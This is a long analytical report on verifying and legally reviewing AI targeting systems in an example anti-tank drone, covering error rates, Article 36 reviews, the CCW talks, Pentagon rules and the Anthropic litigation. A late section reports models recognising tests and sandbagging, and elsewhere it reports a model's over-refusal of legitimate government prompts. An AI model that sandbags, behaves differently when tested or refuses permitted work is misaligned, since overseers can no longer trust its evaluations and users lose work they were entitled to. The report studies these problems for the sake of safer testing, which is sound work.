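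Alternatively, designers could require a second neural network, with its own infrared camera, to confirm each nomination. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that learned components share, and that using different sensors and algorithms reduces this risk. Suppose the second network rejects nine out of ten wrong nominations. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it reduces wrong nominations from 10 in 1,000 to 1. If half of the 10 have a cause that fools both networks, such as an ambulance built on a military hull, all five get through, and the total is about 5.5. Requiring both networks to agree also means missing more tanks. If each independently recognizes 95 percent of tanks, both recognize only about 90 percent, which is below the drone's requirement.

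With **operator confirmation**, simple code can guarantee that the drone does not fire if the operator hesitates or the radio link fails. It cannot guarantee that an approval is correct, and the operator sees the same video as the network. The check is stronger if the operator has information that the network lacks, such as a report from troops who can see the vehicle or a list of ambulance routes.

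The operator also needs time to use that information. The drone's software could ignore any approval that came less than ten seconds after the drone nominated a target, which would prevent reflexive approvals but not inattentive ones. The delay would also let some tanks escape. A force under attack would be tempted to shorten it, as Patriot crews learned to engage early to survive.

The number of weapons a drone carries limits how many wrong strikes it can make, even without a monitor. A drone with two missiles can make at most two before it lands, however badly its network performs. But 100 such drones flown at once could make up to 200, and because they all carry the same network, if one misidentifies a kind of vehicle, the others are likely to as well.

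## Legal review of weapons whose behavior is hard to predict

The lawyers who decide whether a force may use a drone have to foresee what it will hit, so limits on where it flies and how many missiles it carries also matter to them. When a neural network proposes the targets, the lawyers depend almost entirely on engineers' test results. No rule of international law sets an acceptable error rate, and states disagree about whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain the network's outputs.

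### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to check it against the protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state. The article does not specify who carries out the review or what evidence they need, and states do not have to publish the results.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Australia, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* in 2006. The guide says the duty to review new weapons arguably applies to every state, because a state that never checks its weapons cannot be sure it is obeying the rules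 on them.

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted Additional Protocol I. President Reagan declined to submit the protocol to the Senate in 1987, mainly because he thought it gave too much protection to irregular fighters, not because Article 36 requires reviews of new weapons. A new weapon could still break other rules that bind the United States, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention or the 1907 Hague Regulations' ban on weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. The department checks for such violations under its own policy, without accepting any duty under the protocol.

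### Questions about the weapon itself

Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as treaties do for poison gas, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. No treaty bans neural networks, so for the example drone the answer depends on its missiles.

Reviewers also ask whether the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to enemy fighters that serves no military purpose. Doctors and weapons engineers can answer this from the warhead's effects on the human body. The network affects who gets hurt but not how badly the warhead injures them, so its opacity makes little difference to this question.

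Opacity begins to matter when reviewers ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon fails this test if a force cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives the example of the bombs Japan sent toward North America on free-floating balloons in the Second World War. A drone that picks the right kind of vehicle 99 times in 100 would easily pass.

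The drone would probably pass even with a much worse network. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two American military law scholars, argue that a weapon unable to tell civilians from fighters is not unlawful in itself if a force could use it where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas. On that reading, asking whether a weapon is unlawful in itself rules out very few weapons, and most of the legal difficulty lies in how and where a force uses the drone.

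### Questions about attacks

Three rules govern attacks. **Distinction** requires a force to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. **Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be protected.

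A commander normally applies the rules on targeting at the time of the attack, so a review of a rifle hardly addresses them. A weapon that identifies targets takes over part of the commander's work before the attack begins. *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2023) therefore argues that reviewers should also check whether a weapon's functions allow a force to obey those rules. The wording of Article 36 supports this argument because it covers the whole protocol, including its rules on attacks. The American manual concentrates on the weapon itself, although its reviewers can recommend limits on use or extra training.

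The drone's wrong-target rate looks like a measure of distinction, but it counts something different. The network's task is to find armored fighting vehicles, while the law asks whether a particular attack is permitted. Suppose the network makes 1,000 nominations that break down like this:

| What the network nominated | Number | Engineers' count | May the force attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy armored vehicles in action | 988 | Right | Yes, subject to proportionality and precautions |
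| Enemy armored vehicles whose crews are surrendering | 2 | Right | No |
| Enemy supply trucks | 6 | Wrong | Yes, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| Civilian trucks | 3 | Wrong | No |
| Ambulance | 1 | Wrong | No |

The engineers count 10 errors, and the drone just meets its requirement. Six of the nominated targets are ones the lawyer says the force must not attack, including two that the engineers scored as correct. More training images of tanks would not help the network recognize surrendering crews, because its labels have no category for them. The operator has to notice an open hatch or raised hands, so a reviewer should ask whether the video is sharp enough to show them from 1,500 meters.

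The average error rate also hides whether errors follow a pattern. A network that occasionally mistakes trucks of many types for tanks may have the same average as one that nominates every ambulance of one model as a target. A commander can treat the first network's errors as a small general risk, but one who knows about the second network's pattern and sends the drone to a sector that uses those ambulances cannot call the result an accident. Lawyers therefore need the errors listed by vehicle type, along with the network's performance on each protected type.

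The lawyer cannot judge proportionality from an error rate either. Suppose the drone patrols a valley with 20 enemy armored vehicles, and 80 cars carrying refugees drive in. The mix is still within the operating envelope. If the network's errors are independent and it just meets its limit of 1 in 420, it has about a 17 percent chance of nominating at least one of the cars. The operator will probably reject the nomination. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many people are in the cars and how much the attack matters, and the lawyer knows neither when reviewing the drone.

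Test results are still useful to the lawyer. They can show that the network distinguishes vehicles well enough for the force to aim the drone, and they can help a commander choose between the drone and a less accurate weapon. They can also support conditions on the drone's use. Because an Article 36 review must determine whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve the drone for open country, forbid its use near highways and require the operator to have a list of ambulance routes.

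### What the lawyer has to foresee

The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits the reviewer's duty to a weapon's normal or expected use, so the reviewer does not have to imagine every possible misuse. For the drone, expected use would start with its operating envelope. But if commanders are likely to send it over highways because tanks travel there, highways are part of the expected use even if the manual excludes them. Expected use can also change. The Army reasonably assumed that Patriot would move every few hours, but that assumption no longer held in the Gulf War.

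Lawyers have always relied on engineers for this kind of forecast. For a guided bomb, engineers might report that half the bombs land within 5 meters of the aim point. They can also explain how wind or a faulty fin would change that figure, which helps the lawyer judge untested conditions. Engineers have no such explanation for the drone's network, so the lawyer has less basis for judging how it would behave in those conditions.

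The Red Cross guide recommends that reviewers consider the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism and bring in technical and medical experts as well as lawyers. The SIPRI study *Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) recommends starting reviews early and giving lawyers technical training. Without that training, a lawyer who hears that the drone is "99 percent precise" may not know to ask what the other 1 percent consists of, or whether the test images came from the same flights as the training images.

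### Must a weapon be predictable and explainable?

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argues that requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability put existing law's ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. People cannot judge whether a strike would be lawful if they cannot foresee what the weapon will hit.

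The argument is persuasive about predicting a weapon's behavior, but explaining that behavior is a separate matter. A force might know from thousands of realistic trials that the drone almost never nominates buses as targets, without knowing what in the image leads the network to reject them. The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks concerns whether a force can aim a weapon and limit its effects, and does not mention explaining how the weapon works. Insisting on an explanation could also lead a force to choose simpler software that engineers understand over an opaque network that hits fewer ambulances.

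A defender of the Red Cross position could reply that trials justify predictions only for conditions like those tested, and war produces others. Before the drone encounters a muddy ambulance, an explanation might reveal that the network relies on mud to identify tanks. An explanation might also help investigators after a mistake. Without one, they could establish that the network labeled an ambulance a tank, but not whether the cause was the training images, enemy deception or a fault that other drones share.

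The Red Cross's wording allows compromise, because "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning and the ban concerns a weapon's effects, not its internal workings. The drone's developer could argue that "the network confuses these two hulls in images taken from behind" explains an effect well enough.

The drone also fits the Red Cross's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank usually remains a military object, whereas a bus carrying soldiers may carry civilians later the same day. The working paper also proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A version of the drone that selected armored vehicles by itself could meet both conditions, though limiting targets to military objects would not protect a crew trying to surrender.

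Other lawyers and governments put more weight on demonstrated performance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes this approach by requiring "sufficient confidence" from testing and training. Schmitt and Thurnher's desert example suggests how an opaque weapon could be used lawfully. If a drone has two missiles, stays inside a valley that contains only enemy tanks and stops after an hour, a commander can predict the range of possible results without understanding its neural network.

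The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which has been discussing possible rules in Geneva, included this approach in its draft *Rolling text* (2025). The draft would ban the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" in the circumstances of use. To keep effects under control, it suggests restricting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.

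The main weakness of relying on limits is that someone has to know they still hold. Refugees can enter the valley after launch, and the drone would count them using the same network that might mistake their cars for tanks. Tests may not make up for this, because testers could not stage enough encounters with ambulances to confirm the network's limit on them. Demonstrated performance is therefore a reasonable basis for approving the drone where civilians are rare and a commander can check that they stay away, but a poor one for approving it in a town.

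### When a review has to be repeated

An approval covers only the weapon the lawyers examined. The Red Cross guide treats a weapon modified after its review as new, and British practice is similarly strict. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems proposed a narrower rule, under which states should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects.

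After retraining, only tests can show whether a network's behavior has changed significantly. Running those tests is much of the work that a new review requires.

The strongest objection to repeating the review for every new version is practical. A lawyer who receives one every week may soon approve them without reading the results. Delay is also harmful if the new version makes fewer mistakes than the one troops are using. A force could instead repeat the tests automatically and send the results to a lawyer only if errors involving ambulances or other protected vehicles rise above a set level. This would save time but miss any new error the fixed tests did not cover, so the lawyer would still need to review the network regularly.

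The objection is weaker when a commander wants to use the same network in a different place. A move from farmland to a city changes the vehicles, the people nearby and the harm an error could do. Such moves are less frequent than software updates, so a new review is easier to arrange.

Weapons that learn during a mission are harder to review, because the network used in an attack may not be the one lawyers approved. Under the Geneva draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone sent to search one valley from deciding to search another, but it might not stop the drone from adjusting how it recognizes a tank.

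### How states carry out reviews

Few states are known to conduct reviews. More than 170 have the duty, but researchers have generally counted around 20 or fewer with a regular procedure. The true number may be higher, since states can keep their reviews secret. Some governments may assume that the country that made a weapon has already checked it. Under the Red Cross guide, the maker's review is not enough, because the buyer may have accepted different treaties and may plan to use the weapon differently. A state that imports the drone would have to do its own review, possibly without the training images or the detailed test results.

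Four states have described their arrangements publicly:

| State | Basis for the review | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Article 36 | Lawyers in the defense department |
| Sweden | Article 36 | A delegation that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts |
| United Kingdom | Article 36 | Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre |
| United States | Its own policy | Lawyers of the military departments |

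Under the British procedure, reviewers consider whether a weapon could cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether likely changes in the law could affect it. Neither question is on the American manual's basic list. The second could matter for the drone, because the force might use it for decades while governments negotiate over autonomous weapons.

Australia presented its legal review process to the Geneva talks in 2018, and in 2019 described the review as one part of a longer "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design, through testing and training, to an evaluation after its use. This system suits a learned component better than a single approval does, because evidence from real missions can correct a forecast that the lawyers made from test images. But it works only if someone records the errors and reports them to the reviewers.

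Sweden's mixed delegation has the advantage of including engineers in the decision. An engineer can point out that two test sets share the same flights, while a lawyer working alone depends on the program's summary. British and American lawyers can also consult engineers, but the quality of their reviews then depends more on whether they ask.

None of the published British, Australian or American procedures sets a maximum error rate or requires an explanation of how a network works. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same test report and disagree about whether the drone is lawful. Outsiders would rarely find out, because these governments do not normally publish their reviews.

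### The Geneva talks

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group generally decides by consensus. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Other governments want new rules because they see gaps in accountability for what a machine does.

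Drafts of the group's text have repeatedly gained and lost a requirement for predictability. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed an early version's criteria, which included predictability and "understandability". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) quotes a later version that required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". By December 2025 the group had removed that clause. The replacement required only that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. A force might achieve this by limiting the mission instead of understanding the weapon.

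According to the ICRC, the draft report of July 2026 brought back all four requirements. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. For the drone, that rule would have applied to the network itself, whereas the December text focused on the effects of the whole weapon.

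Diplomats from the United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of the September session, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites a Washington Post investigation. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final report also omits explainability, traceability, and references to the design and development of the weapons. It still treats human judgment and control as necessary for complying with the law. IANS does not list the testing provisions among the deletions.

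*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) notes that some of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. That directive also has a loosely worded rule on explainable technology, so the American position is not simply that such standards are useless. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules when it wants to keep a military advantage. A government can rewrite its own directive, as the Pentagon is now doing, more easily than it can change a treaty.

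Nearly 130 countries agreed to the September text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

On November 21, 2026, a conference of the convention's parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold, who favors a treaty, calls the result an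 instrument with no clear content or settled legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that governments left open whether any future measures would be binding.

The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if a later meeting of the convention's parties adopts it as one. The passage Løvold quotes from the mandate does not mention predictability, explainability or testing. The drafters could take those requirements from the July draft, but any single government could block them again.

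## Commercial models and models that change after approval

The drone's developers trained its network for one job, and the force can freeze that network on the day of approval. Armed forces now also buy general-purpose models, which companies train on huge collections of text and images to do many jobs in response to written instructions (prompts). US defense and intelligence agencies have used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's test manual for AI does not cover generative models like these, so testers have to adapt methods designed for narrower models.

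### What changes when the model is bought

Suppose the drone's manufacturer replaces the recognition network with a commercial model that accepts pictures and text. The drone's computer sends the model each video frame with the prompt "Mark every armored fighting vehicle."

The company did not build the model for that task, so any measured error rate applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested. If someone shortened the prompt to "Mark every armored vehicle", the drone might start nominating armored ambulances, even though no parameter had changed. The force therefore has to approve the prompt along with the model, and control changes to the prompt as strictly as changes to code.

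The force does not have the training data either. Its testers cannot count how many tanks in the training images stood on mud, or check whether their own test images were among them. Any picture that was ever on the internet might have been used in training, so testers need pictures that the force took itself and never released. A buyer who followed the York method for safety cases could not complete the stage on data, so the safety case would depend more heavily on test scores.

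A single model can also serve many missions. The one that marks vehicles in the drone's video might also summarize reports from scouts and compile the list of ambulance routes that the operator uses to check nominations. Good performance in one job is weak evidence of good performance in the others. If the model tends to confuse two vehicle types, it may make the same mistake in the video and in the summary, and the operator would take the second mistake as confirmation of the first. Reviewers who approved each system separately could easily miss this shared error.

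Finally, the buyer may be unable to correct the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems, both to ensure that new training data does not harm performance and to respond to new threats. Without those rights, a force that found a problem with how the model handles ambulances would have to ask the company for a new model and accept whatever else had changed in it.

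### Deciding what to retest

According to the district court's order, developers cannot update Claude models the way they update conventional software. Anthropic trains a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Other parts of the system can change while the model stays the same. A cautious drone program might treat the possible changes like this:

| Change | Possible effect | Tests to repeat |
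|---|---|---|
| A new model from the company | Any answer may differ | All recognition tests, then flight and operator trials |
| A new prompt | The model marks a different set of vehicles | All recognition tests |
| The same model, compressed for a smaller processor | Borderline vehicles cross the threshold for nomination | All recognition tests, on the drone's own processor |
| A new filter that blocks some answers | The drone stops nominating in certain scenes | Tests for missed tanks and for delays |
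| Access to a new map database | A wrong entry misleads the model | Tests with false and missing entries |
| A new mission for the same system | The mix of vehicles and civilians differs | Tests in the new conditions, and a legal review |

The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) covers software that developers update continuously. It places regression tests at the build stage, before release and at delivery. With conventional code, testers can save time by running only the tests that involve the changed lines. When developers replace a model, testers can't narrow the tests this way, so they have to run all of them again. The guidebook devotes about one of its more than 160 pages to systems that incorporate AI.

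Repeating every test is quick with recorded images but expensive with flights. Testers also need to compare the old and new models image by image, because total scores don't show which errors are new. Suppose the old model is wrong about 100 of 10,000 recorded vehicles and the new one about 80. The new model might have corrected 70 of the old errors and made 50 that the old one did not. If 12 of those 50 are ambulances, the new model is better on average but makes new mistakes where they matter most. Testers therefore need a separate limit on new errors involving protected vehicles.

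Frequent updates also give bad models more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the company releases a model every month, and each one is exactly at the limit of 1 wrong nomination in 100. A test of 299 nominations without an error passes each model with a probability of 5 percent. Over a year, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

Testers would need 543 nominations without an error for each model, or about 6,500 a year, to bring the yearly figure back down to 5 percent. They would also need new images if anyone had used the old ones to choose between models.

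The program can decide in advance when approval lapses. It might approve one file of parameters, one prompt and one operating envelope, and set the drone's computer not to start if the file or the prompt differs from the approved version. Any change would then suspend approval until the relevant tests were complete. Approval could also expire after a fixed period, because enemy vehicles and camouflage change even when the model does not. The force should keep the previous version so that it can return to it. This is simple if the force holds its own copy, but a company that runs the model on its own computers may retire the old version.

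### The September 2026 software rules

Pentagon rules do not settle these questions. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is the main recent document, an instruction that took effect on September 8 and covers all software, including the embedded software in weapons. It describes software as "never done" and calls for continuous testing instead of a final checkpoint. Developmental and operational testers are supposed to share test events but evaluate the data separately, which partly addresses the National Academies' complaint that strictly separating the two kinds of testing fails for AI.

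For each use of AI, the responsible part of the department must work out the risks, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor the benchmarks while the system is in use. Replacing a model is arguably a new deployment, which would require verification each time. But the instruction has no rule on when a new version ends an earlier approval, and it lets the organization that wants the system set the benchmarks, subject to the department's AI policy and industry standards.

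Measuring performance against a benchmark in combat is hard because someone has to know the right answer. Investigators may be able to establish what the drone hit, but nobody is likely to go back and identify the vehicles it ignored. The force could instead track indirect signs, such as how often operators reject nominations. A rise in the rejection rate from 1 percent to 4 percent would show that something had changed, although it might be the enemy's camouflage and not the model.

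The instruction also requires a record of AI models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, that covers a model a programmer used to write the drone's code but not the model the drone uses to recognize vehicles. The record's purpose, stated in the next sentence, is to assess risk and trace "AI-driven components", which suggests the department meant both.

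Most of its AI rules concern programming. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain accountable for any code that AI generates, and that a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Verifying AI-generated code is easier than verifying a model inside the weapon. If a language model writes the program that keeps the drone above 500 meters, engineers can read the program, test it and perhaps prove it correct, no matter how opaque the model is.

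When the same model writes both a program and its tests, both can contain the same error. If the model treats 500 meters as height above sea level instead of height above the ground, the program will pass its tests, and the drone will fly too low over hills. The instruction applies its review rules to AI-generated tests as well as code, so a reviewer may catch the error, but this becomes less likely as AI produces more code than people have time to read.

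### The January 2026 strategy

The department's AI strategy leaves less time for such work. In a January 9 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with companies so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. The ability to deploy models this quickly will be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

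The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Federal law requires operational testing of designated programs, so the board cannot waive it. But the AI test manual, the system safety standard and the autonomous weapons directive are the department's own rules, and the strategy does not exempt them from waivers or require the board to publish the waivers it grants. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also oversees both the developmental test office and the AI office, so one official is responsible for speeding up AI, testing it and removing tests that slow it down.

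There is a reasonable case for fast approval. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and troops who wait a year for approval would use the worse one in the meantime. For an assistant that drafts supply requests, 30 days of automated tests might be enough, because a clerk can correct a bad draft. But the 30-day goal does not distinguish among the strategy's projects, which range from tools for the department's three million personnel to AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it).

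For the drone, 30 days would be enough to replay recorded video but probably not to fly new trials with operators. This is partly because time on test ranges is scarce, as the StormBreaker program found. A program meeting the deadline would tend to rely on the tests it could automate, which provide the least information about people and unfamiliar conditions.

The strategy also calls for modular designs that let the military replace components at "commercial velocity". Such designs make a new model easier to install and remove, but it may still behave differently from the old one, because a standard interface specifies the format of a model's answers but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

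### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June, combines a push for speed with a policy on assurance. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also test it. The memorandum defines the four terms:

| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | Difficulty for the drone |
|---|---|---|
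| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, in given conditions | No number of tests shows that it never fails |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended conditions | The drone's safety depends on stopping when it leaves its envelope |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action | Nobody can correct a missile strike |
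| Steerability | People can shape its "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives | The memorandum does not explain what counts as internal |

Controllability concerns what people can observe and do from outside the system. An operator's ability to reject nominations and a commander's ability to ground the drones would largely satisfy it, even if nobody understood the model. Steerability seems to require more, because it refers to what happens inside the system. But a company could argue that ordinary training shapes internal behavior because it changes the parameters, or even that a prompt does because it changes the calculations that lead to an answer. Neither training nor prompting requires anyone to explain those calculations. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on all four properties but sets no measure or minimum for any of them.

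Common test methods could supply those measures. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. The methods must cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, which could include retesting after updates. It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline. They could have done so without any public sign, because two White House officials were to review the methods before publication "where appropriate", and some may be classified. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

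The assurance policy also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company made a material change to a model on its own computers without notice, that would clearly violate this requirement. The memorandum does not define "material", so it is unclear whether a new filter or a slightly different prompt would count.

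Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. By then the Pentagon was already in court with one such company.

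### Who may limit or alter a fielded model

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, excluding it from certain military contracts.

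Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that it knew their failure modes. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also described the model as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.

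A supplier can limit a model in several ways, and the district court's order shows how they differed for Claude Gov, the version for national security users:

| Type of limit | In the commercial version | In Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses | Also shapes the model before delivery |
| Filters around the model | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
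| Usage policy | Users agree not to use the model for certain purposes | The same, with fewer restrictions; Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it |

Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The deployed model does not change by itself. Before the department approves a new model, the department and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and evaluations. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not supervise this work. The government did not dispute these facts, and the court noted that the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access.

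The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior through training before delivering it. Limits set in training do sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company and its partners fixed the problem. Those refusals were open, and users noticed them. A model that failed only in a rare military situation would be much harder to catch, because random trials would rarely include that situation, just as they rarely include the one paint pattern that hides a tank.

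On August 27, 2026, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation under one of the laws. The court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's record contained no discussion of why tests before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases.

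A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. The majority considered it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, one judge had called the model "still unpredictable" and another "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case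 Next?*, 2026).

The rulings concern the secretary's powers and the company's rights, not how to verify a model. But if tests cannot reveal a limit that a supplier has hidden, they also cannot reveal every fault it has left in by accident. The Pentagon's argument therefore supports caution about opaque models from any company, including the models the Pentagon wants to field within 30 days. A contract for "any lawful use" removes a legal limit on the model but does not change its error rate.

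The arrangement also reduces safety. Anthropic could retrain a model to correct an error, but it cannot see how the military uses its models, so it learns about errors only if the military reports them.

### When a model behaves differently under test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in service as it did in testing. The drone's original network can break that assumption only by responding to some difference between the test range and the battlefield. A general-purpose language model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented country, an unusually neat scenario or the word "exercise" in the prompt, and behave differently as a result.

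In the documentation they publish with new models, AI developers have reported signs that the models recognize when they are being tested. In other experiments, models have engaged in what researchers call sandbagging. They deliberately gave worse answers than they could, without saying so, when their instructions implied that a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

Such experiments show that the problem can occur in a leading commercial model without its developer intending it. Because the situations are artificial, they do not measure how often a model would behave this way in military work. Hidden poor performance could be worse for a military planner than the shutdown that the appeals court worried about, because a planner can turn to another tool after a refusal but may use a deliberately weak plan.

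Test recognition also undermines the arithmetic of testing. Suppose a model has a true error rate of *p* but makes no errors in the share *r* of tests that it recognizes. Testers will then observe an error rate of

(1 − *r*) × *p*

If the model recognizes nine tests in ten and makes no errors on those, a true error rate of 1 in 100 appears as 1 in 1,000 in testing. Ruling out a true rate of 1 in 100 then takes 2,995 error-free trials instead of 299. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers do not normally know what share of tests the model recognizes, so they cannot simply correct for it.

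But they can look for signs that a model treats tests differently. They might send it each picture and question twice, once labeled as an exercise and once as a live mission, and count how often the answers differ. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be less conclusive because the model might recognize both versions as tests.

Tests built from real inputs are harder for a model to detect. Testers could replay video and prompts from actual missions through a new model, without marking them as a test, and check its answers against what investigators later established. Units would have to keep the recordings, and the government would have to run the tests itself because the supplier has no access to the prompts. These tests would still leave out the situations that matter most in a new war, because no mission has recorded them yet.

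## What interpretability methods can show about a model

Testers who cannot stage enough encounters with ambulances, or who suspect that a model recognizes tests, can examine how the model produces its answers. Interpretability methods study a model's inner workings or trace an output back to parts of the input. They can suggest what the model relies on, which testers can then check by experiment. Unlike formal verification, they do not prove that a property holds for every input in a range.

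Most of the methods use activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output as it processes an input. Unlike parameters, they change with every image or sentence.

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Claim it can support | Test of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One image and the network | How much each pixel affects the answer | These pixels mattered | Randomize the parameters; edit the pixels |
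| Probe | Activations for many labeled examples | A simple formula that predicts the label | This layer holds information about mud | Shuffle the labels; remove the information |
| Features and circuits | Activations for a very large number of inputs | Recurring patterns and the links between them | This pattern responds to mud and raises the score for armor | Rebuild the activations from the patterns; switch a pattern off |
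| Translation into text | Activations from a language model | A written description | The model represents this prompt as a test | Rebuild the activations from the text; check with another method |

Researchers developed attribution maps mainly on vision networks like the drone's. Much of the recent work on the other methods concerns language models, so its results may not carry over to a network that recognizes vehicles.

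### The network that learned the weather

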